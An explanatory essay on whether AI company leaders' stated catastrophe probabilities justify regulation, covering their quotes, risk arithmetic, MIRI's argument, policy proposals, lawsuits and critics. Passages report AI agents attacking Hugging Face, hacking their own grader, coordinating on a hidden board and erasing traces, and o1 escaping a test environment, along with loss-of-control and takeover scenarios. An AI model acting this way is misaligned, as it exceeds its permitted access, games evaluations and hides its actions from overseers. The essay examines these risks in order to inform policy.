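# Do AI lab leaders' own stated catastrophe probabilities justify government intervention?

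## What have AI company leaders said about the risk of catastrophe?

Several people who run leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Some have said it could kill everyone, and a few have given a probability. Nate Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, treat the leaders' warnings as grounds for government action, as do some legislators and litigants. Critics regard these statements as marketing, a bid for favourable rules, or guesses too weak to guide policy. The dispute depends partly on the leaders' exact words, which later accounts have often reported imprecisely.

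A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but people differ on what counts as a catastrophe and by when it would happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Extinction risk refers only to the chance that all humans die.

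The best-known joint warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 and covered by Fortune (2023) the same day. Its single sentence calls on the world to treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the chief executives of Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI and now of Microsoft AI, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, also signed. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, are not on the list, although two of Musk's co-founders at xAI are. The statement contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. The Center kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe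 risks.

### The figures and what they refer to

Some of the same people went further in interviews. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, keeps a dated list of their remarks. The most quoted is Amodei's from 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked him on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He had given a range of 10–25% in 2023, and he repeated that range to Emily Chang of Bloomberg in June 2026, according to the summary published with the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

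Altman came closest to giving a number a few weeks after he signed the extinction statement, in The Atlantic's 2023 profile of him, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* He said people should take the chance of "existential calamity" seriously whether it was 0.5% or 50%, and that his own estimate was closer to 0.5%. He was most worried about a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its makers') designing a pathogen that could spread undetected for weeks. He also mentioned AI hacking into nuclear-weapons systems.

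Hassabis has declined to give a figure. When Lex Fridman raised p(doom) with him in July 2025, in episode *#475* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis called putting a number on it unscientific, according to *Google DeepMind CEO*, a blog summary of the conversation.

| Leader | Figure or words | Date and occasion | Outcome meant | Horizon and condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–25% | October 2023, interview | Something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Neither stated | ControlAI |
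| Amodei | 25% | 17 September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | Things going "really, really badly" | Neither stated | Axios |
| Amodei | 10–25% | June 2026, Bloomberg interview | Collapse of civilisation | No horizon; he said Anthropic's actions lower the risk | *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* |
| Altman | No number; "closer to the 0.5 than the 50" (per cent) | June 2023, Atlantic interview | "Existential calamity" | Neither stated | *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* |
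| Musk | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | March 2025, interview with Senator Ted Cruz | Killer robots "annihilating humanity", in Cruz's words | 5 to 10 years; no condition | ControlAI |
| Hassabis | No number; "non-zero and non-negligible" | July 2025, Lex Fridman podcast | Doom from AI, not further defined | Neither stated | *Google DeepMind CEO* |
| Pichai | No number; underlying risk "actually pretty high" | June 2025, Lex Fridman podcast | p(doom), not further defined | No horizon; he expects humanity to respond as the risk rises | ControlAI |

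An average of these entries would be a probability for an event that nobody described. The outcomes sit inside one another. If everyone dies, civilisation has gone catastrophically wrong, and if civilisation goes catastrophically wrong, things have gone really badly. The narrower event can never be more likely than the wider one:

P(extinction) ≤ P(civilisation-scale catastrophe) ≤ P(things go really badly)

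Amodei's 25% covers a wide range of bad outcomes. He named job losses and national-security outcomes as well as dangerous models, so his answer is compatible with an extinction risk of 20%, 2%, or almost nothing. Press accounts have often presented broad estimates as if they referred to narrower, more extreme outcomes. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described his figure as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and listed Amodei's 10–25% under that definition, although in 2023 he spoke of harm on the scale of civilisation.

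A separate problem is that the estimates have no common time horizon. Musk gave Cruz a period of five to ten years. At a constant yearly risk, a 20% total works out at about 4.4% a year over five years or 2.2% a year over ten. Amodei gave no period, so his figures can't be converted to a yearly rate. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, guessed "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, a period that starts when such AI is built rather than on a calendar date.

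Stated probabilities also depend on assumptions about how people will respond. Pichai told Fridman that if p(doom) became high, all of humanity would work to bring it down, and that this made him an optimist even though the underlying risk was high. He was describing both the risk if nobody reacts and the risk once people do. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 50% without an effective reaction, that such a reaction has a 90% chance of happening, and that it leaves a 1% risk. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1%, or 5.9%. Someone could honestly report either 50% or 5.9%. Altman's "closer to the 0.5 than the 50" is even less precise. Read literally, it allows anything up to about 25%, though he presumably meant much less.

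### How the statements changed

Altman's tone has varied the most of the five. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. That June he told a conference audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports the remark, along with Altman's suggestion that President Obama commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The joke about great companies makes the remark hard to treat as a forecast.

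In January 2023 Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". By June 2025 he was predicting, in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", that the transition would feel "impressive but manageable", and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that he had tempered his warnings. His emphasis had certainly changed, but it is less clear that his view had, because he answered "Yes" when an interviewer asked in October 2025 whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence. In September 2026 he told Axios that AI developers were "sailing in unknown waters". Two months later, in a New York Times interview covered by EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design.

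Musk's probability estimates have stayed fairly steady, but the outcome they describe has changed. In 2014 he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in September 2023 he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero. In 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", which could cover many outcomes. By February 2025 he was giving a 20% chance of "annihilation". That July, after his company released Grok-4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he would like to be alive to see it even if it did not.

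Amodei has come to describe the danger as more immediate. According to Fortune (2024), he acknowledged in November 2024 that the models of the day were neither smart nor autonomous enough to pose much serious risk to people. In his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In the same essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpted, he also asked readers to imagine some 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Yet his range was the same in June 2026 as in October 2023, which is consistent with his growing concern because an estimate without a time horizon can stay the same as the danger gets closer.

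Google's leaders have emphasized different risks. Hassabis said in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and respond to them without the same delay. Pichai told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be "missing out".

Other industry leaders reject the warnings. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AI company AMI Labs, has called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S." and has said that we need a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before we worry about superintelligence. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the discussion to a "moral panic". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes some dangers seriously. He has said that he worries more about an untrustworthy government or company holding very strong AI, and has described deception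 by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk. In August 2026 he published an optimistic manifesto about the technology, which Platformer contrasted with Altman's and Amodei's years of warnings about AI's destructive potential.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, has called people who fear AI catastrophe "a cult", Fortune reported. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also disputed Amodei's warnings. Amodei answered, in an interview that Fortune (2025) covered, that he feels obliged to warn "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right".

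### The warnings of autumn 2026

The statements that reached the largest audience came from employees, not chief executives. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. He wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

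Two of his former colleagues backed him in public replies, which Axios published in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, works on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising highly capable AI, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad might be only a few years away. He added that senior employees tend to worry about it more than junior ones.

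Hubinger's estimate is more specific than anything in the table because it gives a minimum probability of extinction within ten years, but it is still one researcher's opinion. Marks described a pattern among his colleagues without giving anyone's number, so readers can't infer Amodei's own extinction estimate from it.

Senior people at OpenAI issued warnings in the same week. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post, expects that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, humanity will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die".

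Amodei published his own essay that Saturday. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. He wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since the summer and, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of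 dollars in damage, and that worse could follow as capabilities grew. This claim is much more specific than his 25% estimate. It gives a mechanism, a date range and a scale of loss, and the loss he specified was economic. He also argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

Musk responded that "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

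In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to the way people use figures like his. He rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He argued that the risk of misuse depends on safeguards and testing, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He wrote of these risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". He called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

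His 10–25% estimate still stands despite the objection, but if the danger depends on choices, the estimate is partly a forecast of which choices people will make rather than a physical property of the technology. He used "very small" to describe the risk under choices that nobody has yet secured, so that phrase isn't his prediction either.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), and they called on every frontier lab to make the same commitment. They argued that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control"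 (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On that view, solving the technical problem that Hubinger described would not by itself remove the danger.

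## How do those statements become a case for government action?

People who argue from the leaders' statements don't need their audience to settle any technical question about AI. They start from what the builders of the technology already concede. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The people who run the leading AI companies put a sizeable probability on disaster.
2. They know the technology better than almost anyone else.
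3. No company may impose a risk of that size on people who have not agreed to it, and governments do not let other industries do so.
4. The companies will not, or cannot, remove the risk on their own.
5. Government must therefore intervene.

Intervention here means any binding government measure, from disclosure duties through testing, licensing and limits on the speed of development to a ban. The case for intervention depends on a claim that is easy to overlook, that the companies won't fix the problem themselves. Without that claim, the leaders' estimates show only that the companies ought to stop.

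MIRI's leaders state several of these steps, though in different places. A week after Coxon's resignation, Soares (2026) wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that belief in "at least a 10% chance of human extinction if we rush to build superintelligence" had gone mainstream among AI researchers. He called it a "slightly weaker version" of his own view and asked why companies that are so worried do not "just stop". He was appealing more to researchers and employees than to chief executives. The 10% also applies only if people rush to build superintelligence, a condition Amodei did not attach to his broader 25% estimate.

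Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, defended the leaders' sincerity in a podcast interview, Greenberg's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He pointed out that nearly all of them were talking about the danger before they ran these companies. He also said the companies' lobbyists seem to be trying hard to avoid regulation, which is a reason to doubt that the companies will restrain themselves.

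*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* gives the fullest argument that voluntary restraint would fail. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that if OpenAI did close, another company or country would carry on. They conclude that any workable plan must include a step that "strips AI companies of their unfettered power to build doomsday devices".

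The moral premise about consent is closest to Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing shows why consent matters. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic warned investors there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor can decline to buy the shares, but a bystander has no way to opt out of the risk.

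MIRI cites the lab leaders' warnings as evidence, which is awkward because Soares and Yudkowsky don't trust the leaders. They describe the leaders' public writings as "heavy on spin and short on substance" and advise policymakers who accept the danger to give lab heads no sway. MIRI can consistently distrust the leaders and cite their warnings if those warnings are admissions against the leaders' own interest. Someone whose fortune depends on a product has a reason to understate its dangers, so a 10% estimate from that person could serve as a minimum. If the leaders gain from sounding alarming, however, their figures might be too high to serve as a minimum.

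### MIRI's case without the leaders' numbers

MIRI would still call for a halt if every chief executive withdrew his estimate. Soares told a podcast interviewer that he believes there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Soares bases this on an argument about how engineers make AI systems, which he set out in Greenberg's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), another episode of the same podcast.

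Soares begins by claiming that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. They write and understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model, but they don't understand the finished model. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, he described this adjustment as tuning trillions of knobs, trillions of times. A programmer can fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line and changing it. But when ChatGPT began flattering its users too much, Soares said, OpenAI could only instruct it to stop, and that largely failed.

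He then argues that training for good behaviour doesn't guarantee good aims. Human ancestors evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them eat well while such foods were scarce. Once people could manufacture sweets and fast food, the same taste damaged their health. By analogy, a drive that makes a weak AI helpful could make a far more capable one act in ways its makers never intended.

Soares also argues that training a model to solve hard problems tends to make it persistent. His example is a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 had to steal files from several servers. The testers had accidentally left one server switched off. The model found a way out of the test environment, started the server, and made it return the file. Soares expects that a superintelligence with this persistence and the wrong aims would use the world's resources for its own purposes, killing humans as a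 side effect.

Greenberg objected that AI companies had made great progress in controlling their models between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares replied that we would see the same progress whether the models had learned the right aims or different ones that happen to produce the same behaviour in training. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it means years of good behaviour are not evidence for either side. Soares has to rely on theoretical arguments, cases of models misbehaving, and an analogy with natural selection, which he grants is a different process from AI training.

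The Hugging Face attack gave Soares a more substantial example. Carson (2026) wrote in a Fortune opinion piece, *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, that hundreds of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board as they planned the attack, and that they tried to erase the traces. Soares said the incident gave him hope because it demonstrated parts of his argument in public without any known lasting harm. The attack shows that AI agents can coordinate, pursue targets nobody assigned and hide what they are doing, but not that more capable agents would kill everyone, which is the part of his argument that most needs support.

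He therefore wants countries to treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious as nuclear weapons, and said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing one. Few people would support such measures just because a chief executive said there was a 25% chance of things going badly. The leaders' numbers are useful to MIRI mainly with audiences who don't accept the technical argument, since even the companies' own estimates are high enough to alarm them.

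### Would another industry be allowed to take this risk?

Nuclear power is a natural comparison because its regulators put numbers on rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail. To compare an AI estimate with that benchmark, one has to convert it to a yearly rate, which requires a time period. Amodei's figures have none. Hubinger's does: he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If the yearly risk r stays constant and the total is exactly 10%, then:

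1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.10, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

That is about 105 times the nuclear benchmark. The same calculation works for the other estimates that come with a period.

| Estimate | Constant yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% within ten years | More than 1.05% | More than 105 |
| Musk: 20%, if spread over ten years | 2.2% | About 220 |
| Musk: 20%, if spread over five years | 4.4% | About 440 |
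| Soares: more than 50% within ten years | More than 6.7% | More than 670 |

These multiples compare a benchmark for a single reactor with estimates for the whole AI industry. The United States has more than 90 power reactors. If each of them only just met the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year, close to the yearly rate implied by Hubinger's 10%. Most of the hundredfold gap therefore disappears when the comparison is between whole industries.

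The outcomes differ in the opposite direction, and by far more. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the reactor core but caused no known deaths, while Hubinger was talking about the death of every human being. So the comparison supports the argument mainly because the AI outcome would be so much worse, and the ratio of the two probabilities adds little.

The leaders' figures are personal judgements, whereas nuclear engineers calculate their estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. A regulator who finds a reactor too risky can also order a known remedy, such as another backup pump. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, so the only way to meet a nuclear-style limit on AI might be to ban the product.

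Other comparisons don't depend on a probability. Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that airlines and banks have to report serious incidents, and he wants AI companies to do the same. Governments require such reports from airlines whether or not their chief executives forecast a disaster. A reporting duty is therefore easier to defend than a ban, because the case for it holds even if the AI lab leaders' estimates are wildly wrong.

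### The same warnings, different measures

Carson started from Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Altman's agreement, all in September 2026. He wrote that these warnings from inside the industry made it harder to argue that regulation could wait. But he also wrote that the Hugging Face attack was no reason to panic, and his demands were moderate. He asked for guaranteed access for independent auditors, binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations, and mandatory incident reports that would cover internal training and testing.

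Amodei has asked for more government action over time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that Anthropic had considered detailed legislation premature in 2023 and 2024 because lawmakers might impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. The company instead supported transparency laws in California, New York and later Illinois. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models.

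He therefore proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

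In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with employee-level access), speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The last two go beyond the aviation model, since aviation regulators check whether an aircraft is safe but don't limit how quickly manufacturers improve their designs.

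Amodei gave the same p(doom) range in 2023, when Anthropic thought detailed legislation was premature, and in June 2026, when he wanted the government to be able to block models. His policy changed because of new evidence about what the models could do, not because his p(doom) changed. This makes it hard to infer a policy from the number.

Amodei and MIRI disagree most sharply over a halt. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits, and he believes careful developers can make it safe. Soares and Yudkowsky want a globally coordinated halt. That would bind rival states too, so the objection about authoritarian states depends on whether countries could agree on a halt and verify it. Supporters of such an agreement think a race to superintelligence would be worse, but they concede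 that a halt would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

The two sides disagree less about the benefits than they appear to. Bourgon told Greenberg that a superintelligence people could properly steer might bring abundance on an otherwise impossible scale. They mainly disagree about whether anyone can build one safely with methods like today's.

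Whether Amodei's testing regime could work depends on the same dispute. Aircraft certification is valuable because tests are good evidence of how the aircraft will behave in service. Soares denies that tests of a present-day model reveal what a much more capable one would do. If he is right, a model could pass every test and still be dangerous, but if he is wrong, a halt would give up enormous benefits to prevent something that testing could have caught. The leaders' probabilities don't show which view is correct, since a person could believe in a 10% risk and hold either one.

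### How officials and litigants have used the warnings

Politicians began quoting the leaders in 2023. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman the warning from his own 2015 blog post. Blumenthal then softened it by suggesting that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. In the discussion of regulation that followed, Altman asked for a new agency to license the most powerful models.

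Two European leaders then quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted its sentence about extinction in her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023 and called for an international body on AI like the UN's climate panel. The Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement, so the warning supported a policy that already had other grounds. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the same sentence in a speech on 26 October. He took the warning as a reason to learn more before passing laws, announcing an institute to test AI models and saying that Britain would not rush to regulate.

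The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026, came closer in time to the starkest warnings. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang and Brockman. They agreed that companies should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves room for Congress to make the measures law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

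The Accord's reported terms do not rely on anyone's p(doom). In Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the signatories say they are acting because each company has a duty to make its own technology safe and earn the public's trust. The dangers they name are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. Free Press Journal does link the summit to the executives' own suggestions that they should slow down or risk losing control, while Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

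The warnings were therefore part of the background, but the government reached nearly the opposite conclusion to MIRI's. The Accord leaves the decision with the companies, while Soares and Yudkowsky want to take it away from them. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Four nonprofits have asked a court to order what the Accord leaves voluntary. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), they want to stop the development of advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". Claims Journal's *OpenAI,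 Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

The legal case rests on the law against unfair practices, with the leaders' statements as evidence. That evidence could be powerful, because a company will struggle to claim it didn't know about a danger its chief executive has described publicly. But proving that the company knew isn't enough to win. Under California's main statute on unfair practices, the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have already lost money or property because of the practice, and a forecast of a future catastrophe doesn't establish a past loss.

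An earlier lawsuit made narrower use of a company's words. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident described filing a federal suit to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for. The suit didn't require a court to accept any probability of disaster, only to hold OpenAI to its own recommendations.

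## Are the warnings sincere, or do they serve the companies?

The nonprofits suing the AI companies treat the leaders' warnings as admissions, but many critics think the warnings benefit the companies. Some accuse the companies of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Others say that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the products are, or that it distracts from harm AI is already doing. Even a sincere warning could have any of these effects, so showing that a chief executive means what he says does not answer every criticism.

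### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the firms they ought to restrain. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google's deep-learning team Google Brain, accused some large technology companies of seeking it. He told the Australian Financial Review that these companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want open-source rivals, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He added in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that licensing and heavy reporting duties would "pull up the ladder" behind established companies. He accepted that some people who promote these fears are sincere.

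In a post that Futurism covered, LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Meta had an interest too, because it released its models for anyone to download and restrictions on doing so would have hurt it.

By 2025 critics had focused the accusation on Anthropic. In October Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The next month Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun responded that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic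 of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

Amodei answered Sacks within a week in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

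Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn conceded that big restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

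The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden startups with paperwork. It protects a startup less if the startup builds on a larger company's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If a law discouraged the larger company from releasing the model, the startup would lose access to it even if its own revenue were small enough to qualify for the exemption.

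In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Amodei has a genuine safety reason for concern, since a developer can't recall a model or update its safeguards after releasing the weights, but Anthropic stands to benefit commercially whatever his motive.

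OpenAI soon joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies in signing a letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports Amodei saying he had "never advocated" a ban. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as the most isolated of the AI leaders. If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it was doing so conspicuously and without allies.

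### Danger as advertising

Critics charge that the warnings are marketing, because a technology able to kill everyone sounds worth buying. They renewed the charge in September 2026, when Coxon's warning spread just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect saying that their work "demands unprecedented investment". Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a similar case the following month. Investors did not seem alarmed. Peck's *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) called the potential for apocalypse "surprisingly bullish".

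The Chinese news report *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a discussion in which TechCrunch's editors disagreed about how deliberate this was. Kirsten Korosec thought the companies might be showing off without intending to. She said many researchers and executives were probably worried, but each story of a model breaking its limits also showed investors how advanced the technology was. Sean O'Kane replied that recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, did not look like polished publicity. They suggested to him that some companies did not fully understand how their models behaved.

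The charge that the warnings serve the companies does not fit Coxon well. He gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. The extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus is not good evidence of salesmanship either, because American securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, and investors can sue over omissions.

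### Distraction from present harms

The charge that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms is older than the current round of warnings. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender, with two co-authors, answered an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. "The harms from so-called AI are real and present", they wrote, and follow from the acts of the people and companies that deploy the systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

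DAIR recirculated their response when the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement that May, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. One of the institute's research engineers called the new statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it obscured harms including stolen data, exploited workers and computing's damage to the climate.

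Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, made the environmental version of the argument in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), which held that tales of escaping AI agents impress investors while the companies themselves pose the greater threat. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed to data centres and the use of AI in war. Ng has little else in common with these critics, but he also worried that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI and might spend it on the wrong dangers.

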